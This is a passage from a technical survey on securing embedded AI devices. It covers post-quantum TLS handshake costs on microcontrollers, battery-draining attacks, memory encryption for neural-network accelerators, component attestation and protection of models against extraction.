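| Hybrid, ML-DSA-44 | Out of memory | 122 ms, 4.5 mJ | 1,027 ms, 64.1 mJ | 26 ms, 4.6 mJ |

P-256 is an older elliptic curve. On every device tested, ML-KEM-512 was faster than either curve when paired with the same signature, so computing power is no reason to put off post-quantum key exchange.

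The Pico W ran out of memory with every ML-DSA signature larger than ML-DSA-44, and it managed ML-DSA-44 only with the three smallest key exchanges. It therefore can't follow CIRG's advice to use a high security level and a hybrid if it also uses post-quantum signatures. It can run ML-KEM-1024 with an RSA signature in 236 ms. This protects recorded traffic from future quantum computers, but an attacker with such a computer could still impersonate the server.

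These tests ran with no machine-learning model on the chip. Yadav's scene classifier needs about 224 KB of RAM for its intermediate values, which would leave about 40 KB on a Pico W for the network software and the handshake. The device would have to finish the inference and free that memory before connecting.

The ESP32 has the fastest clock of the three microcontrollers but by far the slowest X25519. The library contains hand-optimised X25519 code for the Pico 2 W's processor but none for the ESP32's, so the ESP32 runs general-purpose C code. Making one X25519 key pair on the ESP32 took 380 ms. Each handshake needs two such operations, one for the key pair and one for the shared secret, which together account for about 760 of the 874 ms. P-256 avoids the problem because the library can use the ESP32's circuit for large-number arithmetic with this curve.

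Gillot and colleagues cite another group that generated the same kind of key pair in 14 ms on an ESP32-C6, a related chip with a different processor design. They take this as evidence that the ESP32's processor design is the bottleneck. The other group may also have used a different library, in which case better software might speed up the ESP32 too.

### How large the advantage is

In the paper's tables, the fully post-quantum handshake on the ESP32 (ML-KEM-512 with ML-DSA-44) takes 115.2 ms and X25519 with RSA takes 874.2 ms, so the post-quantum handshake is 7.6 times as fast. The abstract gives the ratio as 8.9, but that figure is based on the 98.1 ms handshake, which combines ML-KEM-512 with an RSA signature.

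Even the 7.6 figure mostly reflects how badly X25519 runs on the ESP32, where a sensible designer would use P-256. The post-quantum pair performs about the same as P-256 with RSA on that chip, running 5% faster but using 8% more energy. On the Pico 2 W, which has optimised code for X25519, the post-quantum pair takes 45% longer than X25519 with RSA and uses 74% more energy. The Pico W is the only one of the three microcontrollers on which the post-quantum pair is clearly better, taking 41% less time than X25519 with RSA.

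The energy figures are also less reliable than the times. On the Pico 2 W, ML-KEM-768 with ML-DSA-65 takes 27% longer than the smaller pair but apparently uses less energy. On the Pico W, P-256 takes 738 ms with RSA and 743 ms with ML-DSA-44, yet the energy rises from 10.9 to 26.7 mJ. Five milliseconds of extra work can't explain that, but drift in the idle power would. Puch and colleagues saw the idle power of a Raspberry Pi 4 shift by up to 0.6 W between measurements. A Pico W draws far less, but a small drift could still distort the few tens of milliwatts that a handshake adds. The abstract's claim of up to 2.12 times the energy efficiency comes from a single pairing, with ECDSA. With RSA, ML-KEM-512 is 1.28 times as energy-efficient as X25519.

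Subtracting idle energy also understates the handshake's energy use on a device that would otherwise be asleep. If the ESP32 draws about 146 mW while awake and idle, like the ESP32-S3 that Yadav measured, a 115 ms handshake uses another 17 mJ. The total is then about 35 mJ, nearly as much as one inference by Yadav's classifier, before counting the energy needed to join the Wi-Fi network.

### Work that the test left out

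Gillot and colleagues turned off the check that a trusted authority had signed the server's certificate. The device still verified the server's signature on the handshake, but in real use it would have to verify at least one more signature, plus another for each additional certificate in the chain. Replacing RSA with ML-DSA-44 added 17 ms on the ESP32 and 32 ms on the Pico 2 W. Each extra ML-DSA-44 certificate would probably add 3,732 bytes and at least as much time.

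The laptop did the signing in this test, so the devices never had to sign anything either. The paper links the uneven ML-DSA handshake times on the ESP32 to the algorithm's variable signing time, but they must have another cause, such as the Wi-Fi.

Variable signing time is a problem for a device that has to prove its own identity. An ML-DSA signer discards any candidate signature that would reveal information about the key, and needs about four attempts on average. Gillot and colleagues cite tests in which an ESP32 took between 165 and 754 ms to sign with ML-DSA-87. An ESP32-S3 draws roughly 250 mW while computing, so at that power one signature would use between 41 and 189 mJ, as much energy as one to five inferences.

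The researchers also did not measure the effect of the extra bytes separately. On a larger board, a Raspberry Pi 3, the post-quantum pair sent 3.34 times as many bytes as X25519 with RSA and was still slightly faster. However, Wi-Fi is fast, and the extra bytes could matter more on slower radios. The post-quantum keys and signatures take about 6,900 bytes more than those of X25519 and RSA. Slower radios use 0.75 to 5.3 µJ to send each byte, so the extra bytes would take 5 to 37 mJ, assuming that receiving uses about as much energy as sending. The whole handshake took 7 mJ above idle on the Pico W, so the radio could easily cancel any saving in computation. On a network that carries four 50-byte frames a day, a post-quantum handshake would take more than a month.

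### Hash-based signatures on Linux boards

NIST has standardised a third post-quantum method, SLH-DSA, also known as SPHINCS+. Its security depends only on that of hash functions, so the attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA doesn't affect it, but signing is extremely slow.

Puch and colleagues measured complete TLS 1.3 handshakes on a Raspberry Pi 4. A handshake using early versions of ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44 took 5.0 ms and 34 mJ, about the same as one using elliptic curves, which took 5.1 ms and 35 mJ. A handshake with SPHINCS+ signatures took 2.7 seconds and 19,281 mJ, 567 times as much energy as the ML-KEM and ML-DSA handshake. The energy ratio is more trustworthy than the absolute values, because every reported energy is about twice what the board's power draw implies. At about 3.3 W, a 5.0 ms handshake would use about 16 mJ, half of the reported figure.

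Making a SPHINCS+ signature took 2,630 ms and verifying one took 2.6 ms, so the paper's measurements contradict its claim that slow verification caused the 2.7 seconds. The server ran on the same board as the client, so the energy figure includes the server's signing. A sensor that only verifies SPHINCS+ signatures would avoid nearly all of this work, although it would have to receive 7,856 bytes for each one. A faster variant signs in 126 ms, but its signatures are 17,088 bytes long.

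*Energy-Aware System-Level Evaluation of Post-Quantum TLS on Embedded User Equipment* (Hoque and Aydeger, 2026) reports a much smaller penalty. On Raspberry Pi 5 boards connected over 5G, hash-based signatures took up to four times as long as lattice-based ones such as ML-DSA and used up to twice the energy. Time spent waiting for the 5G network and the choice of a faster variant may each explain some of the difference.

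*Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (Gillot, Buchanan and Tehrani, 2026) reports the highest energy use for a single signature. A Raspberry Pi Zero needed 62 seconds and 24.8 J to sign once with a larger version of SLH-DSA, enough energy for about 640 inferences by Yadav's classifier. Verification used 0.04 J. The paper suggests using SLH-DSA to sign firmware, which suits small devices because the vendor signs each update once on a powerful computer and the devices only verify it.

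The same paper reports that ML-DSA-44 signs almost as fast as ECDSA on a Raspberry Pi 4 (15.6 ms and 13.6 ms), but this is probably an artefact of the method. Puch and colleagues measured 0.91 ms for ML-DSA-44 and 0.10 ms for ECDSA on the same model of Pi. The longer times seem to come mainly from starting the OpenSSL program for every signature, which hides a ninefold difference between the algorithms.

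### Cheaper ways to connect

A device that reports often can avoid most full handshakes. After the first one, a TLS 1.3 server can send a ticket that lets both ends derive a new key from the old session. When the device reconnects, it presents the ticket, and neither side sends certificates or signatures. In the tests by Puch and colleagues, this session resumption raised handshakes per second by a factor of 1.6 for the lattice-based pair and about 500 for SPHINCS+.

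How much security a resumed session loses depends on how much of the handshake the two ends skip. They can still run a fresh key exchange, which keeps past sessions secret if someone later steals the ticket's key. If they skip that too, only symmetric operations remain, which need little computation, but a thief who gets the key can decrypt every recorded session that depended on it. The device also has to store the key while it sleeps, and anyone who captures the device can extract a key kept in ordinary flash. TLS 1.3 also allows data in the first resumed message, before the server has answered. An attacker can record and replay such data, so this message is unsuitable for a command like "open the door".

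Tickets last at most seven days, so an ESP32 could do a one-second hybrid handshake once a week and resume the session in between. That would use little enough energy for it to follow CIRG's advice. It doesn't help the Pico W, which would still run out of memory during the weekly handshake.

Pre-shared keys remove even the first full handshake. The manufacturer puts a random key into each device and gives the server a copy. A long random key also withstands quantum computers, since Shor's algorithm doesn't work on ciphers or hashes. But the server holds a secret for every device, and an attacker who copies the database can impersonate every device. With certificates, the server needs only public keys to recognise its devices.

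The Internet Engineering Task Force designed EDHOC, a compact handshake that supplies keys for OSCORE, for very slow networks. In its smallest form, its three messages total about 100 bytes, partly because they use short references to public keys that the other side already has. Those keys must be distributed securely beforehand. EDHOC also relies on elliptic curves. An ML-KEM-512 key exchange alone takes 1,568 bytes, so a post-quantum EDHOC would lose most of its size advantage.

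A hardware accelerator speeds up the calculations without changing the protocol, as the ESP32's P-256 times show. However, nobody can update its circuit in the field. A chip with a fast unit for P-256 may have none for ML-KEM, and a flaw in the unit lasts as long as the chip. The ESP32-S3's AES unit, for example, leaks its key under voltage faults.

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that mainly protects the device's long-term identity. It holds the private key and signs on request, so the key never enters the main processor's memory. Signing in software can leak the key, and Gillot and colleagues cite an attack that recovered an Ed25519 signing key from wolfSSL with only 4,000 power measurements. Malware on the main processor can't copy a key held in a secure element, but it can still request signatures. The keys that encrypt messages normally stay in the main processor's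 memory, so the secure element doesn't protect them. Many secure elements support only RSA and elliptic curves, so a product that needs ML-DSA signatures before 2031 may need a different chip.

### Draining a battery with handshakes

An attacker can make a battery-powered device open connections until its battery is empty, silencing it without breaking its encryption.

If the device accepts incoming connections, the attacker can repeatedly send ClientHello messages with random keys, which take almost no computation to make. The device has to run a key exchange and sign the handshake each time before it can tell that the request isn't genuine. If the device only makes outgoing connections, someone on the network can interrupt every handshake so that the device keeps retrying. An attacker can also wake the radio repeatedly, which uses energy even if the device rejects each request at once.

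Suppose an attacker keeps an ESP32 busy with post-quantum handshakes. Each handshake uses 17.7 mJ over 115 ms, which adds about 154 mW to the 146 mW the chip draws when awake but idle, for a total of 300 mW. A device that wakes once a minute to run an inference and otherwise sleeps averages 0.64 mW plus its sleep power. A battery that would last a year at 0.64 mW would be empty in about 19 hours at 300 mW. A handshake that used less energy wouldn't help much, because the attacker could force more of them and the chip would be awake either way.

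Cookies stop the crudest version of the attack, in which the attacker sends requests from forged network addresses. Before doing any expensive work, the device answers with a cookie:

cookie = MAC(k, client's address, hash of the ClientHello)

MAC is an authentication code that takes little computation, and k is a secret that only the device knows. The caller has to return the cookie in a second ClientHello, which it can do only if it receives messages at the address it gave. The device checks the cookie by recomputing it, so it stores nothing in the meantime. This adds a round trip for honest callers. But a ClientHello with a post-quantum key, such as a 1,184-byte ML-KEM-768 key, may not fit into one packet, and the device then has to store the pieces before it can check anything.

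Cookies don't stop an attacker who uses a real address, and they don't help when the device itself is the client. Rate limits work in both cases. If the ESP32 attempts at most one handshake a minute and sleeps in between, the attack uses about 50 J a day, plus the energy for waking up and joining the network. The 1,440 daily inferences use 56 J, so the battery would last roughly half as long as it would without the attack. Without the rate limit, it would last less than a day under attack.

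An attacker who uses up the limit on connection attempts also blocks legitimate connections. Many clients double their waiting time after each failure, so after half an hour of interference the device may stay offline for another half hour. This is harmless for a soil moisture sensor, but a smoke detector or heart monitor should reserve some connection attempts for alarms, and its designer has to include the energy for them in the battery budget.

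## Protecting data that moves between chips on one board

A secure connection ends at the device's processor, which decrypts whatever arrives. The decrypted data may then cross several more wires inside the device, and an attacker who holds the device can probe any of them. In *TNPU*, Lee, Kim and colleagues follow the data from the sensor to the processor, on to an AI accelerator and out to the cloud, and argue that every step needs protection. The exposed links usually run between the sensor and the processor, between external memory and the chip that computes, and between the processor and a separate AI chip.

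Suppose a vendor sends a new 627 KB model over TLS, and the processor decrypts it once and writes it to an external flash chip. The weights then cross the memory wires unencrypted at every inference, so a thief who clips onto the flash chip's pins can copy them without touching the network traffic. Stronger designs can have the same gap. Oesch and colleagues point out that a TEE cannot protect weights once it releases them onto an exposed bus, and that encrypting an FPGA's configuration does not cover weights that the FPGA loads from external memory.

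The simplest defence is to keep the model entirely within a microcontroller's own flash and RAM, if it fits, so that it never travels between chips. This is rarely possible on Linux boards, and it was not possible for Yadav's larger scene classifier.

### Encrypting memory one block at a time

Processors that protect external memory divide it into blocks, often of 64 bytes. To write a block, a circuit between the processor and the memory takes three steps:

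1. It raises the block's version number, which counts the writes to that address, say from 6 to 7.
2. It encrypts the data with a keystream, here called a pad, as a secure channel does. The address and the version number together serve as the nonce, since no two writes share both.
3. It computes a tag from the encrypted data, the address and the version number, and stores the tag in memory with the data.

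To read the block, the circuit recomputes the pad and the tag. It can start computing the pad before the data arrives, so decryption adds little delay.

Because the tag covers the address, checking it detects both changed data and valid blocks copied to another address. But if the version numbers are also stored in external memory, an attacker can save a block with its tag and version number and restore all three later, and the check will pass because they still match.

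General-purpose processors prevent this replay with a tree of version numbers. Eight version numbers form a group with its own tag and version number, the version numbers of eight such groups form a group one level up, and so on until a single group remains, which stays on the chip. Old data then causes a mismatch at some level of the tree. With 1 GiB of memory and 64-byte blocks, the tree has eight levels, so one read can cause up to seven more. A cache for recently used groups avoids many of these extra reads.

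This protection takes up memory and bandwidth. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) notes that Intel's SGX, a TEE for PC processors, used a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block, which adds 11% to the memory needed. An 8-byte tag per block adds another 12.5%.

### Version numbers that nobody has to store

MgX reconstructs version numbers from the known schedule that a neural-network accelerator follows. A general-purpose processor has to store them because it cannot predict how often a program will write to each address.

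Suppose the accelerator is processing its 1,042nd image. Layer 3 writes its outputs with the version number (1042, 3). When layer 4 reads them, the controller already has the version number needed to check them. The weights stay the same until the next update, so they can share one version number. Two counters on the chip, which an attacker outside it cannot change, replace the stored version numbers and the whole tree. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the image, an accelerator running ten inferences a second would take over 200 million years to run out of version numbers.

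*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) applies this principle to an accelerator that keeps data private without relying on the processor that controls it. None of the accelerator's instructions can output private data unencrypted, whatever order the processor runs them in. The processor supplies the version numbers for reading, because a wrong number only makes the data decrypt to nonsense. At the start of each session, the accelerator picks a new memory key and resets its counters, so a power failure does not cause it to reuse a pad.

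GuardNN can therefore keep data secret without tags, but a user who also wants correct answers needs them. TNPU instead keeps one version number per array of data in a TEE on the main processor, so the software in the TEE has to be trustworthy. In simulations, removing the tree made a small accelerator 10.0% faster and a larger one 7.5% faster.

### Large accelerators and small ones

The overhead depends heavily on the accelerator. In the table, only the first row comes from working hardware, and the others are simulations.

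| Design | Accelerator | Protection | Extra memory traffic | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN prototype | FPGA with 128–1,024 multiplier blocks | Encryption only | – | 0.2–3.1% |
| GuardNN simulation | 65,536 units, 24 MB on chip | Encryption and tags | 2.4% | About 5% |
| MgX | 1,024 multiplier blocks, 1.9 MB on chip | Encryption and tags | Almost none | Under 1% |
| SecureLoop | 168 units, 131 KB on chip | Encryption and tags | Depends on the network | 39–886% |
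| SeDA | 1,024 units, 480 KB on chip | Encryption and tags | 0.03% | Under 1% |

The text of the GuardNN paper reports a simulated slowdown of 1.05%. The paper's comparison with other methods lists a factor of 1.05 for one network and gives this as 5%, so the 1.05% figure is probably a mistake.

GuardNN's simulated accelerator is modelled on Google's first TPU, a 331 mm² data-centre chip that draws 75 W. Hua and colleagues estimate that the accelerator would need 344 small AES engines, which would add 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power. But 1.8% of 75 W is 1.3 W, about 150 times what the heartbeat monitor on the small Lattice FPGA draws. GuardNN's FPGA prototype needed three AES cores of 9,000 lookup tables each, which together took more than nine times the logic of the entire heartbeat network.

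*SecureLoop*, by Lee, Yan and colleagues, reports the highest overhead in the table, for a small accelerator. A compact AES engine takes 11 clock cycles to process 16 bytes, or about 1.5 bytes per cycle, while the simulated memory delivers 64 bytes per cycle. Even with three engines, the accelerator spends much of its time waiting for decrypted data. With protection, AlexNet, an older image classifier, took 1.39 times as long to run, and MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, took 9.86 times as long.

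Encryption engines that finish a block every cycle would largely solve the problem, but three of them need 416,700 logic gates, equal to about 35% of the logic in Eyeriss, a low-power accelerator. The compact engines need 56,700 gates, or about 5%.

These slowdowns probably don't apply to microcontrollers, because their memory is much slower. The simulated memory delivers 64 bytes per cycle at 100 MHz, or 6.4 GB a second. A typical external memory chip with eight data lines at 80 MHz delivers at most 160 MB a second, and one compact encryption engine can process about 145 MB a second. The engine also uses little energy. Encrypting and authenticating 16 bytes takes 277 pJ, so processing all 627 KB of Yadav's model would take about 11 µJ, or 0.03% of the energy of one inference.

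### Fewer tags

Once the version numbers are gone, most of the extra traffic comes from the tags. A small accelerator cuts each layer's data into tiles that fit its memory, and the tiles one layer writes often differ in shape from those the next layer reads. To check a tag, the accelerator has to fetch the whole block the tag covers, so a tile that straddles two blocks can double the traffic. SecureLoop searches for block shapes that suit both layers.

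*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines all the tags of a layer into one by exclusive or, so that this single tag can stay on the chip. If the tags covered only the data, swapping two blocks would leave the combined tag unchanged, so each tag also covers its block's position in the layer. The accelerator can check the combined tag only when the layer is complete. Until then it computes with unchecked data, which is safe as long as it discards the results if the check fails.

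In a simulation of an accelerator like the one in Samsung's Exynos 990 phone chip, SGX-style protection increased memory traffic by 28% and made inference 21% slower. MgX-style protection with a tag for every 64 bytes increased traffic by 13% and made inference 11% slower. SeDA's overhead was below 1% on both measures. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that memory access used 30% more energy with SGX, 13% more with MgX and less than 1.6% more with the paper's own design.

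The advertised 12% gain over earlier work is relative to the MgX-style design with a tag for every 64 bytes. That comparison is a little unfair to MgX, because using large blocks is one of its main ideas. With a tag for every 512 bytes, the MgX-style design was only 2.9% slower than an unprotected accelerator.

The newest design, Seculor, again uses an accelerator with 168 units and only 32 KB of shared memory. In *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026) choose the block boundaries before the model runs, so the accelerator never checks overlapping data twice. They report 91% less tag traffic. Compared with one tag per tile, latency fell by 24% for AlexNet and 87% for MobileNetV2.

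In another test in the same paper, with 16 to 128 KB of memory, the gain for MobileNetV2 was at most 34%. The larger figure may count only the time that protection adds. On an accelerator with nine times as many units, even Seculor's overhead reached a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, so the overhead of protection is still significant when a fast accelerator has slow encryption.

### A shortcut that gives away the key

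SeDA also tries to save chip area, but this part of the design looks unsafe. A 64-byte block needs four 16-byte pads, so AES must run four times. Using the same pad for all four parts would have the same weakness as repeating a nonce. Many values in a neural network are zero, so, as Xuan and colleagues explain, the most frequent encrypted value is probably the pad itself, which an attacker could use to decrypt the rest of the block.

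Their solution is to compute one pad and combine it with a different round key for each part. Round keys are the intermediate keys that AES derives from its main key. But if two neighbouring parts are both zero, combining their encrypted values cancels the pad:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (pad ⊕ k₁) ⊕ (pad ⊕ k₂) = k₁ ⊕ k₂

AES-128 derives each round key from the previous one in simple, reversible steps. The combination of two consecutive round keys is enough to calculate both of them, and then the main key. An attacker who finds 32 zero bytes in the right place could decrypt everything in memory.

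The 2026 version uses random combinations of round keys, which makes the main key harder to recover. But any two pads in a block still differ by one of only 1,024 values, and those values change only when the key does. A designer should instead run AES separately for every 16 bytes, which takes more area but keeps SeDA's savings in tag traffic.

### Checking what is at the other end of a wire

Encrypting a link between two chips requires a shared key, and each chip needs to know that it is sharing the key with the right partner. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF, does for components what the TLS handshake does for computers:

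1. The processor and the component agree on a protocol version and algorithms.
2. The component sends its certificates.
3. The processor sends a random number, and the component signs it to prove that it holds the matching private key.
4. The processor can ask for signed hashes of the component's firmware and settings.
5. The two can agree on session keys and encrypt everything that follows.

On a slow connection, sending the certificates can take longer than the calculations. I²C, a common two-wire link, carries about 44 KB a second at 400 kHz, so 2,000 bytes of certificates take 45 ms. Three ML-DSA-44 certificates and a signature would take about 0.3 seconds. The processor can avoid most of this delay by storing the certificates and later comparing only a short hash.

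Hua and colleagues measured the set-up time for GuardNN, which uses its own elliptic-curve key exchange instead of SPDM. The exchange took 23.1 ms on a small processor inside the FPGA. The whole prototype draws about 15 W, so the exchange uses roughly 0.35 J, as much energy as nine inferences by Yadav's classifier. Loading the weights took another 2 to 43 ms, depending on the network. The accelerator does both once per session, so the added time and energy matter mainly for a device that switches its accelerator off between images.

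A secured sensor link adds a tag to each reading or image, and sometimes encrypts it too. This stops an attacker from replacing the camera with a circuit that plays back old footage. The AES unit on the STM32L562 would need only about 0.6 ms and 12 µJ to decrypt and check a small image of 9 KB. The sensor is usually the obstacle, because most cheap sensors have neither a cipher circuit nor a safe place to store a key. Lee and colleagues cite the Waspmote, a sensor board with built-in AES encryption, as an exception.

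### What a microcontroller buyer can get

Processors use SPDM mainly in servers, to check graphics cards, network cards and drives. The MIPI Alliance, which defines the most common camera interface, has also based a security framework for car cameras on SPDM. Small battery-powered products rarely use SPDM or the MIPI framework. They usually authenticate components with a secure element that answers a random challenge over I²C, which proves only that the secure element itself is genuine.

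Memory encryption is more widely available. The STM32L562 can decrypt external flash as the processor reads it, and the ESP32-S3 can encrypt both external flash and external RAM. Neither adds an authentication tag to each block or prevents replay. The STM32L562 decrypts by XORing the data with a pad, so an attacker who flips a bit of an encrypted model weight flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, without knowing the key. On the ESP32-S3, flipping one encrypted bit changes 16 bytes of the decrypted data unpredictably.

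Hashing the weights at start-up detects a permanent change, but an attacker who controls the wires can deliver the correct weights during the check and altered ones afterwards. If the weights fit in the device's own RAM, the device can prevent this by copying them there before hashing them.

Full protection for accelerators, with tags and version numbers, exists mostly in research. According to Feng, Feng and colleagues, commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect accelerators only in a coarse, fixed way, which reduces performance by 10 to 20%.

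### What encrypted memory still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of memory but leaves the addresses visible, and these can reveal a model's architecture. Suppose an attacker sees an accelerator read 16,384 bytes that it has just written, read 2,304 bytes that it never writes, and then write another 16,384 bytes. The first read is probably a layer's input, the second its weights, and the write its output. At one byte per value, a 32-by-32 image with 16 channels takes 16,384 bytes, and a layer with 3-by-3 filters, 16 input channels and 16 output channels has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights. Other layouts fit these numbers, but few are plausible. The attacker repeats this for every layer.

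Researchers have recovered network structures this way from accelerators with encrypted weights, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. GuardNN and MgX treat the structure as public, and TNPU, SeDA and Seculor exclude the attack from their threat models. The loss is small if the device runs a published architecture such as MobileNetV2. If the architecture is secret, the attack gives a competitor part of the design and makes it easier to build a substitute model for testing adversarial examples.

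The addresses reveal nothing about the input as long as the accelerator does the same work for every image. Accelerators that skip zeros to save energy do different amounts of work for different images. In tests of one such method for MgX, the number of memory accesses per image ranged from 1.94 to 2.24 million. Encryption still works, but an observer learns something about each image from the count.

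Hiding the memory access pattern would require dummy accesses or a fixed schedule for all memory traffic. *Obsidian* (2024), a tool for planning secure accelerators, models a traffic shaper, among other circuits. Dummy traffic uses the same scarce bandwidth that the tag-saving designs are meant to free, and the overheads in the table don't include it.

A processor may pass all its own checks while a separate AI accelerator chip runs altered firmware. Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring only the processor does not verify the accelerator attached to it. SPDM can measure the accelerator's firmware, but only if the accelerator supports it and the processor has the expected firmware hash. Otherwise, the processor can send test inputs with known correct answers, though malicious firmware could recognise those inputs and answer them correctly.

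## Proving which model ran and limiting who can query it

A secure channel proves only that the sender can use the right key, so malware on the device can send false results with valid authentication tags. To trust a result, the server also needs evidence that the intended program and model produced it. A related problem for the vendor is that anyone who holds the device can query the model repeatedly and train a copy on the answers.

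### From secure boot to proof of execution

Secure boot, also called authenticated boot, begins with a small program in the chip's permanent memory. This program checks the vendor's signature on the next piece of software and runs that piece only if the signature is valid. That piece can check the next one in the same way. Secure boot doesn't show a remote server that these checks took place, which signed version is running, or whether an attacker has taken over the software since it started.

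Remote attestation gives the server such evidence. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, describe the exchange:

1. The server sends a random challenge.
2. The device uses a secret key to compute an authentication code over the challenge and its entire program memory.
3. The device returns the code.
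4. The server compares it with the value it expects for the approved program.

The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. Malware that could read the key could still compute the answer of a clean device, so the hardware has to keep the key from all software except the attestation routine. In VRASED, a design for very small microcontrollers, a circuit monitors the address of every instruction and memory access. It resets the chip if any other code accesses the key or if something interrupts the routine. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) sets out Arm's common format for these signed statements on its own chip architecture.

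Attestation describes the program memory only at the moment of the check. Malware can infect the device, falsify some results and delete itself before the next check. RATA, an extension of VRASED, adds a circuit that records when the program memory last changed and includes this record in the device's response. If nothing has changed, the device needs to authenticate only the record. On an 8 MHz microcontroller with 8 KB of program memory, this shortened a check from one second to about 50 ms.

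Even a device that has held the right program all along may not have used it to produce a given reading. Proof of execution ties a result to one run of a program. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) introduced a design, later called APEX, for low-end microcontrollers. A circuit controls a one-bit flag that no software can change. The flag is 1 only if the program ran from its first instruction to its last without interruption, and nothing else altered its code, data or output before the device authenticated them. The server receives the output with an authentication code that covers the program, the output and the flag.

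Proof of execution can't rule out an attack through a bug in the approved program. Input that overflows a buffer can make the program's own instructions run in the wrong order without changing any of them. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe two extensions that address this. Tiny-CFA logs the destination of every jump, and DIALED also logs every input, so the server can repeat the whole computation. For an image classifier, DIALED's log would contain the image, which local inference was supposed to keep on the device.

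### Why the model doesn't fit in secure memory

VRASED and APEX need extra circuits beside the processor core, so a product designer can't add them to a finished chip. Many microcontrollers on sale have TrustZone-M, which divides memory and peripherals between a Secure World and a Normal World that run on the same core. Normal software can enter the Secure World only at fixed entry points, and its attempts to read secure memory cause a fault. The Secure World typically holds the keys, the attestation code and other small, sensitive programs.

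The Secure World seldom has room for a model. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a board with 256 KB of RAM, of which the Secure World had 64 KB. Its small image classifier needs 76 KB. A designer could reserve more secure memory, but that would leave less for the rest of the software. The inference code would also share the Secure World with the keys, so a bug in that code could expose them.

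Many designers split the model, protecting some of its weights and leaving the rest in ordinary memory. On phones and computers they do this mainly for speed, because running a whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can take up to 50 times as long as running it on an unprotected graphics processor.

### How public models undo the split

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) identifies five ways designers have chosen which part of a model to protect: the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, a random selection of middle layers, or only the non-linear steps, with the remaining weights scrambled.

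All five are vulnerable because vendors commonly start from a public pretrained model and train it further on private data. An attacker can download the same public model, replace its weights with the exposed ones wherever possible, and train the result on a few of the device's answers. The public weights are a good starting point for the parts the attacker can't see.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, compared these copies of split models with copies of a model kept entirely inside a TEE. The copies of split models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate. Copies of an unprotected model were 4.57 times as accurate, so the weakest split gave almost no protection.

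Protecting a larger part of the model helps, but the vendor can't easily tell how much is enough. For the four methods that allow the protected share to be adjusted, matching the security of a fully protected model required protecting 82 to 97% of the computation on average. The required share ranged from 5 to 100%, depending on the method, the model and the data.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to vendors training the model first and splitting it afterwards, when the private data has already influenced every weight. Their design, TEESlice, splits the model before training on the private data. It leaves the public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces, called slices, on that data. Only the slices contain secrets, and they stay in the TEE. Training starts with many slices and removes the least important ones for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.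 On average, 3.44% of the computation had to run in the TEE, and attacks did no better than against a fully protected model.

The public part runs on the graphics processor, which would normally see all the values passing between layers. TEESlice hides them by adding random numbers r to a layer's input x before sending it out. For a layer with weights W, the TEE recovers the right output by subtracting Wr, which it has computed in advance:

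W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

Each r is safe to use only once. Some other designs save time by making their random numbers from combinations of a small stored set. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this reuse can expose the protected weights.

TEESlice may work less well on microcontrollers. Its protected share was below 1% for VGG, a very large image classifier, but 7 to 12% for AlexNet, which needs far less computation. Models with a few hundred thousand weights could need an even larger share. Kiri and colleagues also warn that spreading slices over many layers forces the chip to switch repeatedly between the two worlds.

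*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting the model after training, but chooses the protected weights more carefully. It estimates how much each block of weights would help a thief, then protects blocks until a simulated attack does at most one percentage point better than an attack on a fully protected model. It ran 5.85 times as fast on average as designs that protect every layer, but its security depends on the simulated attack being about as good as a real one.

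TEESlice and TensorShield both assume that the attacker can query the device at most about once for every 100 training examples, but neither design enforces this limit.

### VECODI's third environment

VECODI enforces a limit on queries. It also keeps the inference code out of the Secure World and protects it from malware in a third environment, which Kiri and colleagues call Shangri-La. Creating this environment relies on the Secure World's ability to change which memory is secure while the chip is running.

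Between inferences, the inference code and the decrypted weights are in secure memory, where normal software can't read them. When a request arrives, the Secure World takes five steps:

1. It checks the request's signature and the number of inferences already used.
2. It turns off interrupts, so that no other program can run on the chip's only core.
3. It makes the environment's memory non-secure and starts the inference code there.
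4. When the code has finished, it erases the working memory, makes the rest secure again and updates the usage counter.
5. If the user asked for a proof, it signs the result.

The inference code runs with ordinary privileges, so a bug in it can't expose the keys in the Secure World. The code can also use the larger normal RAM.

The vendor controls access with an authorisation token, a signed message that contains a user's public key and the maximum number of inferences. The user signs every request. Each request carries a higher counter value than the last, so nobody can replay an old one. The Secure World rejects requests once the user reaches the limit.

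The signed result covers the program, the model's identity, the counter, any settings and the output, but not the image, so a server can check the result without seeing the image. The inference program reads the camera itself, which prevents malware from substituting a stored picture. But the proof covers only the code that reads the sensor, so someone can still hold a photograph in front of the lens or feed false images into the wires behind it.

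Direct memory access (DMA), which lets a circuit copy data without involving the processor, may be another gap, because turning off interrupts doesn't stop it. Kiri and colleagues assume a chip that can restrict DMA by memory region and explain how this protects the environment between inferences. They don't explain what would stop a transfer that malware sets up just before an inference, when the same memory becomes non-secure. Their published tests cover forbidden reads and writes by normal software, replayed requests, an exhausted limit and a forged model identity, but not this case.

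The design's threat model excludes physical attacks other than copying the flash memory, which the design counters by encrypting the private weights. A voltage glitch that made the chip skip the usage-limit check would let an attacker query the model beyond that limit.

### What the headline figures leave out

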